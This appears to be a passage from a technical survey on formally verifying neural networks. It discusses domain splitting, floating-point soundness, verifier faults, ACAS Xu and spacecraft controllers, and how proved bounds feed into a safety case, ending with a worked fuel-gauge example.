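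Using interval arithmetic to compute the bounds, the loop proves that the example network f(x) = tanh(2x) − tanh(x) never exceeds 0.5 on [−1, 1] after bounding 13 intervals. Seven of them pass and together cover the domain. Their widths range from 0.5 on the left half of the domain to 0.125 between 0.25 and 0.5. If the claim is instead f(x) ≤ 0.25, the loop tests x = 0.5, the centre of [0, 1], and returns it as a counterexample.

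The loop also finds the narrow bump of the network g, which all 21 grid tests missed. To check g(x) ≤ 0.5, it runs the network at 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625, and the last output is almost 1, which disproves the claim. Interval arithmetic proves the claim on every interval that excludes the bump, so the loop tests and splits only the intervals that contain it.

The work increases as the limit approaches the true maximum. To prove f(x) ≤ 0.301 when the peak is 0.3003, interval arithmetic needs intervals less than a thousandth wide near the peak. Linear bounds can use intervals about 0.05 wide there, because their error shrinks with the square of the width. If the limit equals the maximum exactly, the loop may never finish. For a continuous network, the loop eventually settles every other claim if the bound's error shrinks to zero with the size of the region.

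### Splitting inputs or neurons

Splitting an input can narrow the ranges of many neurons at once, and it works for any activation function. But halving each of n inputs once produces 2ⁿ boxes, which is 32 for five inputs and about 10²³⁶ for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

Splitting a ReLU neuron divides the domain according to the sign of its weighted sum. The number of parts depends on how many neurons have a kink in their range, not on the number of inputs. Small changes to one image leave many neurons on one side of their kinks, so neuron splitting suits local robustness. In the MNIST tests by Amir and colleagues, it solved more than twice as many queries as input splitting. Over a wide box, most neurons may have a kink in their range, and input splitting is often better when there are few inputs.

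Some networks are hard to verify by input splitting even when they have only two inputs. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, give the example x + ReLU(y − x), which equals the larger of x and y. For x and y in [0, 1], the output never exceeds 1, but linear bounds on the whole square give an upper bound of 1.5. On a smaller square of side h in the corner where x = y = 1, they give 1 + h/2, which is still above 1 for any h. A single split along the line y = x proves the limit of 1, because the output is y on one side and x on the other.

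Hjort and Rezine argue that ordinary input splitting has difficulty terminating on such networks. It has that difficulty with the claim checked here because the claim's limit equals the exact maximum. If the limit were 1.01, a corner square of side 1/64 would pass. Oblique cuts still help by reducing the number of pieces.

### Cuts along oblique planes

Their program, DCut, takes the direction of each cut from a neuron. Bound propagation encloses the neuron's weighted sum between two linear functions of the inputs. DCut then creates up to three regions:

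- Where the lower function is at least zero, the neuron is active.
- Where the upper function is at most zero, the neuron is inactive.
- Where zero lies between the two functions, the neuron is still undecided.

DCut also rotates the coordinates so that one new axis is perpendicular to the cut. A box in the new coordinates may extend beyond the region it encloses. In the example, the box around the half where y ≥ x still gives an upper bound of 1.5. But DCut records that the neuron is active there and repeats the calculation in the original coordinates, where the output is y and the bound is 1.

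Hjort and Rezine compared DCut with ReluVal, a 2018 program that splits one input at a time, on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. DCut needed fewer regions in 93.53% of cases, including one where it needed 64 and ReluVal needed 33,000. But it was faster in only 11.58% of cases, because it solves linear programs to find the limits of each rotated region. Still, 90.62% of its runs took less than 10 seconds. The comparison isolates the effect of oblique cuts, but it does not show whether they would help the strongest current verifiers, which compute tighter bounds.

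### What NP-completeness means for a small network

Verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, so a method that was fast in every case would also solve many other hard problems quickly. One of these is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition looks like "A or B or not C". A network with one hidden layer can represent any such list.

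The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 means true. For the condition above, let s = a + b + (1 − c). The network computes 1 − ReLU(1 − s), which equals 1 if s is at least 1 and is smaller otherwise. It adds up these values for all the conditions, then subtracts x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each input x, which is the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1. With m conditions, the output never exceeds m, and it reaches m only if every input is exactly 0 or 1 and every condition holds. The output therefore stays below m over the whole input space exactly when no choice of true and false values satisfies every condition.

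This construction needs one input for every logical variable, so it does not show that networks with five inputs are hard to verify. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* proves that for a network with one hidden layer and a fixed number of inputs, the time grows only polynomially with the number of neurons. Each neuron's kink is a plane through the input space. In n dimensions, p planes create at most

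C(p, 0) + C(p, 1) + … + C(p, n)

regions, where C(p, k) is the number of ways to choose k planes from p. Twenty neurons have 1,048,576 patterns of active and inactive states, but with three inputs at most 1,351 of them occur. The network is linear in each region, so a linear program can check it.

Polynomial growth can still require a lot of computation. With 300 neurons and five inputs, the formula gives an upper limit of about 2 × 10¹⁰ regions. The result also covers only networks with one hidden layer and "two-level lattice" networks, which take minimums and maximums of linear functions. Rewriting a deep network as a lattice can make it exponentially larger.

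A complete proof for a small control network may take only seconds even though verification is NP-complete, but having few inputs does not guarantee this. The only way to find out is to run a verifier on the network.

### ACAS Xu from table to networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports no conflict. The original design looks up the advice in tables, using the previous advice and six variables: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), its relative heading, the two speeds, and the time until the aircraft are no longer separated vertically.

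*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) reports that these tables take up over 2 gigabytes, too much for older aircraft computers. The 45 networks that replace them need about 3 megabytes. There is one network for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine intervals of the time to vertical conflict. Each network takes the other five variables as inputs and has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons each.

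Most proofs about these networks are open-loop, meaning they cover the network's inputs and outputs but not the aircraft's motion. Property 1 in the standard tests limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower. Property 3 requires that this advice not be preferred when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Hjort and Rezine report proofs of property 1 for 44 networks and property 3 for 39. Each property covers only part of the input box, so proving them all would still leave the advice unchecked in the rest of the box.

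A closed-loop proof follows the aircraft and controller together over time. Clavière and colleagues start from every position where the intruder enters the 8,000-foot range of the sensors. They divide the circle of positions into 629 arcs and the possible headings into 316 intervals, which gives 198,764 cells. For each cell and each one-second control period, the procedure does the following:

1. It computes boxes that enclose every position the aircraft can reach during that second.
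2. It bounds the network's scores over the box of states at the start of the second and lists every advisory that the network could choose.
3. It follows each possible advisory into the next second, merging nearby boxes when there are more than five.

If a cell fails, the procedure splits it into eight, up to two times. After about 12 days on two 12-core processors, it had proved 90.3% of the starting states safe, meaning the aircraft never came within 500 feet of each other. The proved share fell to around 75% when the intruder approached from the front left or front right.

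The analysis neither proved the other 9.7% safe nor found collisions there. The 20-second limit on each encounter may explain some of these unresolved cases. The procedure counts a start as safe only if the intruder leaves sensor range within that time, but two aircraft on nearly parallel courses at the assumed speeds can stay in range for over a minute. Clavière and colleagues suggest switching to a more robust controller whenever an encounter begins in an unproved cell, which makes a partial proof useful.

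The result also depends on strong simplifications. Both aircraft fly at the same altitude, at fixed speeds of 700 and 600 feet per second, and the intruder never turns. Each starting state can therefore be described by two numbers, the position on the circle and the heading, but analysing even this two-dimensional domain took 12 days.

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, remove the time limit by combining two proofs. The first uses control theory to find a set of allowed actions in each state that keeps the system safe forever. The second is an open-loop proof that the network always chooses an allowed action. When one car follows another, for example, the allowed accelerations depend on the gap and the relative speed. The conditions defining allowed actions usually contain squares or products, which standard verifiers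 do not accept, so the method encloses them between linear conditions and checks exactly the cases that these leave undecided. For networks that advise aircraft to climb or descend, Teuber and colleagues proved safety for unlimited time in some scenarios and listed all the regions containing counterexamples in others.

### Networks that replace equations

An error bound over a whole domain is easier to obtain when the reference function is a known equation. Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, study networks that approximate the rates of change of physical systems. In each box, they replace the reference function with its tangent plane at the box's centre plus an interval that contains the remaining error. A verifier then checks whether the network can differ from any function in this enclosure by more than a tolerance ε.

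If the verifier finds a point where the error might exceed ε, the program computes the true error there. If the true error is above ε, the point is a counterexample. Otherwise, the program splits the box along the input that contributes most to the error of the tangent plane. If the remaining-error interval is wider than ε, the program splits the box without running the verifier.

One of the test systems is a water tank whose level changes at the rate 1.5 − √x, for x between 0.1 and 10. The square root curves a thousand times more sharply at 0.1 than at 10, so an interval near 10 can be about 30 times as wide for the same error. A uniform grid would have to use the narrow intervals needed near 0.1 across the whole range.

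The method certified networks with three layers of 64 neurons for all nine test systems. An earlier approach, which passes the nonlinear equations directly to a solver, timed out after an hour on seven of them. Two of the nine systems contain root terms whose slope is infinite at zero. The published formula for the remaining error does not apply there, so those two proofs must use some other enclosure near zero.

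A much harder test compared two networks trained on the Lorenz system, a standard model of chaos with three variables. The reference network had five layers of 1,024 neurons, and the smaller one had five layers of 128. Proving that their outputs differ by at most 0.6 took 89 hours and 3.5 million boxes. That bound is small compared with the rates of change, which exceed 1,000 in magnitude in parts of this domain, but it doesn't include the larger network's own error.

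In another test, a network predicted 50 steps of a system with two variables. Its mean squared error on validation data was 0.002, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.045. The program certified 97.2% of the domain but found 1,955 counterexamples with errors above 0.1. The uncertified part also contains points with acceptable errors, because the program rejects a whole box after finding one counterexample in it.

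### Spacecraft guidance and braking distance

Evans and Armellin (2026), in *Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods*, combine domain splitting with polynomial bounds for networks that steer spacecraft. They put the network into the equations of motion and compute a polynomial that maps the starting position to the outcome at an event, such as the closest approach to a target. If the polynomial's estimated error is too large, the program splits the domain and computes a new polynomial for each half. Interval arithmetic then bounds each polynomial.

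For a rendezvous in orbit, the program created 35 regions and found 30 of them safe. For a flight from Earth to Mars, it created 478, and the bound on arrival speed exceeded the limit in a large part of the domain. Moving the starting point even slightly in some directions led to a region that failed. Evans and Armellin call these regions unsafe, but a bound above the limit means only that the method did not prove them safe.

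The assessments of safe regions are not full proofs either, because the program only estimates each polynomial's error. It fits an exponential curve to the sizes of the polynomial's terms and extrapolates to the next order. Evans and Armellin treat this estimate as an upper bound, but it can be too small. For tan(x) on [−1, 1], the same fit to a polynomial of order 5 predicts an error of 0.078, while the true error at x = 1 is 0.091. Their method could be rigorous if it enclosed the error with interval arithmetic, as the Taylor models described earlier do.

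Aircraft braking is closer to the look-up tables that Zakrzewski wanted to replace. In *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*, Urban considers networks that replace a slower calculation and help warn pilots if the runway is too short. Her toy example has six inputs (weight, temperature, altitude, speed, wind and slope), 12 ReLU neurons, and two outputs that represent landing and going around. The claim is that the landing output is always greater than the go-around output when every scaled input lies in [−1, 1].

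Interval arithmetic shows only that the difference between the outputs lies between −6,171 and 5,000, which neither proves nor disproves the claim. It gets the lower limit by letting two neurons in the last hidden layer reach their largest values together, which no input can cause. Accounting for the dependence between neurons raises the lower limit above 900, which proves the claim without splitting the input space.

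The table compares these cases. "Inputs varied" counts the variables that the analysis allowed to change independently.

| Case | Inputs varied | Network | Claim | Time | Share not proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine model systems | 1 to 3 | 3 layers of 64 | Error at most 0.007 to 0.25, depending on the system | 3 to 193 s | None |
| Compressed Lorenz network | 3 | 5 layers of 128 | Within 0.6 of the larger network | 89 h | None reported |
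| Prediction of 50 steps | 2 | Encoder, linear step and decoder | Error at most 0.1 | 64 min | 2.8% |
| ACAS Xu, closed loop | 2 | 5 networks with 6 layers of 50 | No collision | 12 days | 9.7% |
| Orbital rendezvous | 2 of 4 | 5 layers of 32 | Close approach at low speed | Not given | 7.8% |
| Earth–Mars transfer | 3 of 7 | 5 layers of 64 | Limited arrival speed | Not given | Large |
| Braking toy example, intervals only | 6 | 4 layers of 3 | First output greater | Not given | 100% |

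The range of the inputs, the tolerance, the quality of the bounds and the number of control steps all affect the result, so the number of neurons alone does not explain the differences. The braking network is by far the smallest, but plain intervals prove nothing about it, while networks with 192 neurons took minutes at most. Mathiesen and colleagues warn that the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs when the system's variables interact strongly.

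### What the competitions measure

Researchers compare verifiers every year at VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report on the sixth edition in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and Wooding's *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (2026) announced the seventh for July 2026 in Lisbon. In a report on ARCH-COMP, a separate competition for closed-loop behaviour, Sasaki (2026) points out that VNN-COMP uses open-loop claims.

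A good result at VNN-COMP therefore shows that a program can settle many stated claims about networks within a time limit, but not how much of an operating domain those claims cover or whether a controller that satisfies them is safe. Engineers choosing a verifier should look at its results on problems with about as many inputs and as wide boxes as their own, because a program that does very well on small changes to photographs may use neuron splitting that helps little on a wide box.

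### When "the whole input space" has a meaning

A claim over a whole box makes sense for a control network, whose inputs are physical quantities with known limits. But the box contains only the variables the network receives. Urban's toy network has no input for the condition of the runway, so a proof over all six inputs cannot show that an aircraft will stop on an icy runway.

By contrast, a 28 by 28 pixel greyscale image with 256 brightness levels can take about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ forms, nearly all of which look like random noise. Interval arithmetic can still bound a digit classifier's scores over this whole space almost instantly. But nobody can specify the correct digit for every input, so there is no claim of correctness over the whole space to prove.

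Robustness has this problem too, even though it only requires similar inputs to receive the same answer. A classifier that uses more than one class cannot be robust everywhere, because the label has to change somewhere on the straight line between two images with different labels, and an arbitrarily small step across that point changes the answer. A robustness claim about the whole input space must therefore make an exception near the boundaries between classes.

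One way is to require stability only where the classifier is confident, as in the version of global robustness that *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* considers. A slope bound K that holds over the whole space can prove this kind of robustness without splitting. By the margin formula given earlier, if the best score for any input, including noise, leads the second best by more than √2·K·ε, no change smaller than ε alters the input's class.

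The guarantee can be true but of little use. For the MNIST classifier with a norm product of 236, it covers a change of 0.1 only if the lead is more than 33, which real images may never reach. A network with a built-in limit of K = 1 needs a lead of only 0.14. The guarantee doesn't establish that the answer is right in either case, so a classifier that confidently labels noise as a seven can satisfy it.

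Another way is to replace the image space with a smaller domain that people can describe. Wu and colleagues did this by verifying a classifier together with a network that generates altered images. Zakrzewski did something similar by laying his grid over the physical state of a fuel tank instead of the sensor readings. For a camera, the variables might be an object's position, its distance and the lighting. Branch and bound can then cover every combination, but the proof applies only to images that the model of the camera can produce. It doesn't cover a dirty lens or an unexpected object unless the model includes them.

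## Whether a proof holds for the software that runs

The proofs described so far treat the network as a formula over the real numbers. The software evaluates that formula in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant binary digits and rounds the result of almost every operation. Double precision keeps 53 digits, single precision 24 and half precision 11.

A proof with a large enough margin usually still holds after this rounding. The example network f(x) = tanh(2x) − tanh(x) peaks at 0.30028, so the claim f(x) ≤ 0.301 has a margin of about 0.0007. In single precision, rounding changes the output by less than a millionth. In half precision, neighbouring numbers are 0.00049 apart near tanh(2x) ≈ 0.786 and 0.00024 apart near tanh(x) ≈ 0.486. If the software gets both values wrong by one such step, in opposite directions, the output can just exceed 0.301, making the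 claim false for the software even though it is true for the formula.

### The order of addition

Suppose a neuron adds the values 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the software raises an alarm if the total exceeds 0.6. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 and raises the alarm, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6 and does not.

The difference can be much larger when big numbers cancel. Single precision cannot store 2²⁴ + 1 (16,777,217) and rounds it to 2²⁴. Evaluating 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 2. If the calculation starts with 2²⁴ instead, each added 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0.

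Engineers often don't choose the order of operations. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, explain that it depends on the processor, the software libraries and even the number of inputs processed together. On parallel hardware it can also vary from run to run. Zakrzewski's point that a network with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same input therefore applies to the software only if the order is fixed too.

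### Proofs that fail in floating point

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard efficiently found cases that contradicted the results of two verifiers. According to Szász and colleagues, Jia and Rinard's method works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different precisions.

Szász and colleagues removed that restriction by building MNIST classifiers that work normally in some computing environments and misclassify almost every image in others. With one of these networks, processing images on a graphics processor (GPU) in batches of ten instead of one at a time raised accuracy from 0.11% to 98.11%. They tested eight verifiers in ten configurations. All ten detected the hidden behaviour in the easiest order-dependent network, but none detected it in the hardest one or in the precision-dependent network.

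These networks were designed to deceive, and the hardest one behaved normally in all eight environments tested. Its hidden behaviour would not matter in a controller that always adds numbers in one known order that doesn't trigger it. The precision failures matter more in ordinary engineering, because all the verifiers could miss what a network does in a number format other than their own.

In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) also examined ordinary networks. He started with a formally proven program that certifies robustness from slope bounds, using exact fractions. For three normally trained classifiers running in single precision, he found false certificates only for input changes between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. He also searched ordinary 8-bit images at the sizes of change normally used for these networks, 0.141 to 0.3, and found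 no false certificates.

Murray then added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST classifier and cancelled the addition in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this barely changes the network's output, but neighbouring single-precision numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so the rounding errors become large. The altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly. The program certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images, and at least 24 of these certificates were false. Murray made this change deliberately, but a badly scaled network could have the same weakness by accident.

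### Faults in the verifiers

Verifiers can also contain ordinary programming errors. These are hard to notice when one verifier reports a proof and no other tool can find a counterexample. In the 2023 competition, for example, Marabou reported proofs for every claim in one benchmark, and the organisers later found the results unsound.

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) train networks to have known counterexamples. They train each network to give a wrong answer at a chosen input while resisting attacks elsewhere in the surrounding region. They keep a counterexample only if strong attacks, including one with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, fail to find it. The benchmark has 26 networks and 206 hidden counterexamples. Each counterexample makes the claim being checked false, so any reported proof of that claim reveals a fault in the verifier.

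They tested four verifiers, one of them in two versions, and found faults in three.

| Verifier | False claims reported as proved | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 10 when splitting neurons, 7 when splitting inputs | Error in a shared library, since corrected |
| NeuralSAT | 10 when splitting neurons, 4 when splitting inputs | The same error |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | Unknown, possibly its use of an external solver |
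| Marabou, 2024 version | None | – |
| PyRAT | None | – |

The shared error concerned layers that average the values in a small sliding window. The library treated the window as always moving by its own width and gave no warning when it did not. Two verifiers that agree may therefore share the same error. The clean results for PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou are also limited, because neither supports the networks behind 19 of the older Marabou version's 29 false proofs.

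Zhou and colleagues mix in claims without planted counterexamples so that developers cannot assume every claim is false. Kaulen and colleagues state that all claims in the version in the 2025 competition had counterexamples, so a developer could have avoided penalties on it by never reporting a proof.

SAT ReLU, another benchmark with known answers, turns logic problems into networks much like the 3-SAT construction described earlier. Tsao and Talbot ran several verifiers on nine of its 100 claims in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, with the attacks that normally look for counterexamples before the proof begins switched off. α,β-CROWN and the GPU version of PyRAT each reported two false claims as proved. α,β-CROWN had made no mistakes on this benchmark in the 2025 competition, where attacks were switched on.

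Tsao and Talbot blame rounding, although they did not trace the individual errors. The explanation is plausible because these claims fail only where every input is exactly 0 or 1, so a tiny rounding error can change the answer. Claims with a wide margin are much less sensitive to rounding.

### Rounding intervals outwards

Interval arithmetic can account for its own rounding errors by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. For 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 in double precision, this gives an interval from 0.6 to 0.6000000000000001 in either order of addition. A verifier that rounds this way cannot wrongly certify that the total never exceeds 0.6.

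The interval always contains the real-number result, but it may not contain the software's result. When 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ is evaluated from left to right, every step is exact and the interval contains only 2. Software that adds the same terms in a different order can return 0. Szász and colleagues prove that the interval contains the software's result if the verifier follows the same order of operations in the same precision. They suspect that, when the order is unknown, finding an order that is safe for all cases is NP-hard.

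Outward rounding also takes time, because the processor has to keep switching between rounding directions. PyRAT offers it on ordinary processors, but in Tsao and Talbot's test that version settled only one of the nine claims when given five minutes for each. The GPU version cannot offer it because the library it uses does not let programmers control the rounding direction.

In *A domain-theoretic framework for robustness analysis of neural networks*, Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2023) calculate slope bounds with outward rounding and as many digits as necessary. They acknowledge that the method does not scale to large networks, but recommend such methods for checking the results of faster ones.

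### Narrowing ranges in both directions

Tsao and Talbot combine outward rounding with continuous constraint programming in JET, a solver they presented in 2026. JET gives every neuron's value a range and treats each weighted sum and activation function as a constraint linking these values. It then assumes the claim being checked is false and looks for a contradiction.

For example, suppose x = y + z, with y and z both between 0 and 1, and the claim can fail only if x is at least 1.5. For the claim to fail, y and z must then each be at least 0.5. JET passes such deductions forwards and backwards through the network. If a range becomes empty, the region contains no counterexample. Otherwise, JET continues with branch and bound on the inputs.

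JET gave no wrong answers in the nine-claim test, but it settled only two claims, both by finding counterexamples, while NeuralSAT settled eight. JET can in principle handle tanh and the sigmoid directly, though these tests used only ReLU. Its constraints describe the network over the real numbers, so a proof from JET would still need an allowance for rounding in the deployed software.

### Adding a margin for rounding

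Murray provides such an allowance for classifiers. If the best score leads another by m, and K is a slope bound on the difference between them, the usual check is m > Kε. Murray instead requires

m > Kε + E₁ + E₂,

where E₁ limits the effect of rounding on the lead at the tested input and E₂ limits it at every other input within ε. Both terms are necessary because the slope bound applies only to the real-valued network. The argument has to go from the software's scores to the exact scores at the tested input, and back to the software's scores at the other one.

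The error limits build up layer by layer, because each layer can enlarge the error it receives and also adds its own. A sum of n products has a rounding error of at most about n·u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is the largest relative error of one operation, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in single precision. These limits hold for every order of addition, which outward rounding alone does not guarantee. The program must check separately that no value becomes too large to store.

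For many small control networks, the allowance for rounding error is tiny. Suppose a network has five inputs and 20 tanh neurons, the absolute values of the terms in each weighted sum add up to at most 10, and so do the absolute values of the output weights and bias. In single precision, the total rounding error is then at most about 0.00005, including a small amount for errors in computing tanh. Widening a bound on the network's output by this much rarely matters. In half precision, the same calculation gives about 0.4, which would make most bounds useless.

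Murray's theory excludes tanh and the sigmoid because the software that computes them adds its own rounding error. To include them, an engineer would need a guaranteed limit on that error from the supplier of the mathematical library.

On five of six ReLU classifiers in single precision, the allowance reduced the share of certified test inputs by 0.2 to 6.1 percentage points. On the sixth, a CIFAR-10 classifier, the share fell from 46% to 19%. Measuring part of the error with a double-precision run raised it to 33%. Certification took a few milliseconds per input. The method certified no inputs in half precision. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, but the program that applies it is unverified Python.

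He knows of only one other public verifier, ERAN, that accounts for floating-point execution on networks of this size. In single precision, ERAN lost most of its certificates on most of the models. It includes DeepPoly, one of the methods that failed to detect some of Szász and colleagues' altered networks, so an engineer should check which precision and order of operations ERAN's guarantee covers.

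### Verifying the arithmetic itself

A verifier can also include rounding in the function it analyses. This is simplest for a quantised network in fixed-point arithmetic, where every value is a whole multiple of a fixed step. With a step of 1/4096, the software stores 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 as 410, 819 and 1,229. These add up to 2,458 in any order, as long as no intermediate total is too large to store. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a possible way to achieve sound verification because its rounding error has a known limit.

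Interval or linear bounds can include the rounding error at each step, which makes the bounds looser, while an exact analysis has to handle the jumps that rounding creates. The proof also applies to only one number format, so the verifier has to be run again if the rounding step changes.

General software verifiers can analyse the program code of floating-point networks. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports results for eight of these tools on 912 tasks. None correctly proved more than 76 claims. One tool, PeSCo, produced between 10 and 27 false proofs, depending on how it modelled the mathematical functions. This approach currently seems practical only for small networks and simple claims.

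### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also write out its proof for a smaller program to check, which is often much easier than finding the proof. For the slope bound of 2 on the example network, the solver had to find the multipliers 2 and 4, but a checker only has to multiply out one equation. To check the branch-and-bound proof that f(x) ≤ 0.5, a checker would confirm that the seven intervals cover [−1, 1], then bound the output on each one. If the checker calculates in exact fractions and uses bounds guaranteed to contain tanh, an error in the verifier cannot make it accept a false claim.

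The checker must be correct, and the verifier must record enough detail for every region. Zhou and colleagues note that existing proof-producing methods are tied to particular verifiers, so they cannot check the answers of most other tools. Yang and colleagues' system for binarised networks, described earlier, is one working example.

A checked proof about the real-valued network still does not cover rounding in the deployed software, as Murray's false certificates show.

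### What current tools offer

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) includes the developers' descriptions of all 13 tools that took part. Only PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness, and only on ordinary processors. None of the developers mentions proof certificates. ACT, another entrant, detects faults by comparing the outputs at sampled inputs with its computed bounds. Engineers can run the same check on the deployed software, where any output outside a supposedly proved bound reveals a problem.

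The competition changed its rules because of rounding. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that met the conditions only within a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample to the same claim could both count as correct. In 2026 the organisers ran each counterexample through one fixed version of the software on an ordinary processor. A counterexample that met the output conditions only to within 10⁻⁴ still earned points, but it could not overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases may give different results in other software. For the same reason, a floating-point proof that relies on a particular processor, library or number format has to be repeated when any of them changes.

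## What the bounds contribute to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Proved bounds can supply part of the evidence, but the argument also depends on facts about the equipment around the network.

### NASA's checks for a flight-control network

*Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems* (Mackall, Nelson and Schumman, 2002) gives guidance for networks that finish training before flight. Its main example is a network that flew on a modified F-15 fighter. The network estimated stability coefficients, which describe how strongly the aircraft responds to changes such as a movement of the rudder, and passed them to the flight-control software. It consisted of small subnetworks, each with three to five inputs and one or two hidden layers of tanh neurons.

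Three of their checks resemble value bounds, slope bounds and guarantees between test points:

- Compare each output with the range that the requirements allow, and clip any output that leaves it.
- Calculate first and second derivatives around selected points, to find places where the output is not smooth. They call this sensitivity analysis.
- Test the network between its data points, to make sure there are no unexpected jumps.

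These tests check only individual points, so they can miss a narrow error between them. Nearly all the sample test points lie halfway between training points. On a grid with step 0.1, halfway points would detect the narrow bump of the network g, which peaks at 0.55. But if the bump were 0.025 further left, it would change every test result by less than 0.01.

Another weakness of the sample test data is that nearly all the test values closely match the average of the two or four training values around them. For instance, the training values at 5 and 7.5 degrees are 0.00093 and −0.001758, and the test value at 6.25 degrees is −0.000415. The test therefore in effect compares the network with linear interpolation of its own training data, so it cannot reveal an error in those data.

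The sample requirements limit the largest error to about 15% of each coefficient's range. Mackall and colleagues suggest deriving such limits from the effect of errors on the aircraft. In one study, the aircraft had to remain stable and pleasant enough to fly when engineers raised three important coefficients by 100% and when they lowered them by 50%.

That study doesn't fully justify the 15% limit, because it expresses changes as a share of the coefficient's value instead of its range. Suppose a coefficient ranges from 0 to 1 and its correct value is 0.1 in some flight condition. An error of 15% of the range could raise it to 0.25, an increase of 150%, or lower it to −0.05, which has the wrong sign. The study covers neither change.

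### Criteria for an acceptably safe network

A year later, Kurd and Kelly, in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, proposed four criteria for networks in safety-critical roles. They distinguished between arguments based on testing, which rely on the outputs at chosen inputs, and arguments based on analysis, which rely on how the network works. A highly critical application needs both, but they found that earlier work had relied mostly on good test results.

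Bounds can support each criterion, but never on their own.

| Criterion | Useful bound | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The network computes the intended function | Error bound | The reference function is right |
| Its behaviour is predictable and repeatable | Slope bound, for similar inputs | The weights and the order of operations are fixed |
| It tolerates faulty inputs | Slope bound, for small errors inside the domain | A guard handles inputs outside the domain |
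| It produces no hazardous outputs | Value bound or error bound | The limits match the hazard |

The right bound for the last criterion depends on the hazard. A value bound is enough if only outputs beyond some limit are dangerous. If a wrong output can be dangerous even within that limit, the safety case needs an error bound.

Kurd and Kelly thought the main obstacle was that nobody could say what a network's individual weights did. They hoped for designs in which each weight had a meaning. A bound partly avoids this obstacle because a program calculates it from all the weights without explaining any of them. The bound still counts as analysis because it covers inputs that nobody has tested.

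They also accept a network that reproduces only part of the intended function, if engineers can identify and control all the hazards for that part. A proof that leaves some regions unresolved can therefore be useful if the software keeps the network from operating in those regions.

### A worked argument for a fuel gauge

The example network f(x) = tanh(2x) − tanh(x) can illustrate a complete argument. Suppose it replaces φ, the 21-entry table from the earlier comparison, and that this table corrects a fuel gauge for the tilt of the aircraft. The input x runs from −1 to 1 as the tilt runs from −10 to 10 degrees, and an output of 1 means a correction of 1,000 kg. The aircraft figures are invented, but the network figures are the bounds already calculated.

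1. **Hazard.** The gauge shows more fuel than the tank contains, and the aircraft runs out of fuel before landing.
2. **Tolerated error.** The aircraft's safety assessment allows the correction to be wrong by at most 35 kg.
3. **Input domain.** The tilt stays between −10 and 10 degrees.
4. **Proved error bound.** The network differs from the table by at most 0.0049, or 4.9 kg, everywhere in this domain.
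5. **Rounding margin.** In single precision, rounding changes the output by less than a millionth, or 0.001 kg. The argument allows 0.1 kg.
6. **Guard.** The software detects readings outside the domain before they reach the network.

The argument must also allow for errors in the tilt sensor and in the table. Write x for the true tilt, x′ for the sensor's reading, f̂ for the network as the software computes it, and T for the correct correction. Then

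|f̂(x′) − T(x)| ≤ |f̂(x′) − f(x′)| + |f(x′) − φ(x′)| + |φ(x′) − φ(x)| + |φ(x) − T(x)|.

The four terms on the right are the errors from rounding, the network, the sensor and the table.

| Source of error | Limit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding | 0.1 kg | Analysis of the arithmetic |
| Network compared with table | 4.9 kg | Proved error bound |
| Tilt sensor, wrong by up to 0.1 degree | 9.8 kg | Sensor specification and the table's steepest slope |
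| Table compared with the real tank | 15.0 kg | Calibration measurements |
| Total | 29.8 kg | |

The total is below 35 kg, so the argument succeeds. The argument is conservative because it adds up worst cases that may never occur together.

The argument in the table accounts for the sensor error with the table's own steepest slope, 0.98, which anyone can calculate from neighbouring entries. It can do this because the error bound holds at the sensor's reading as well as at the true tilt. If an engineer used the network's slope bound instead, with the value of 3 calculated from the weights, a sensor error of 0.1 degree could change the output by 30 kg, and the total would be 50 kg.

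### Guarding the edge of the domain

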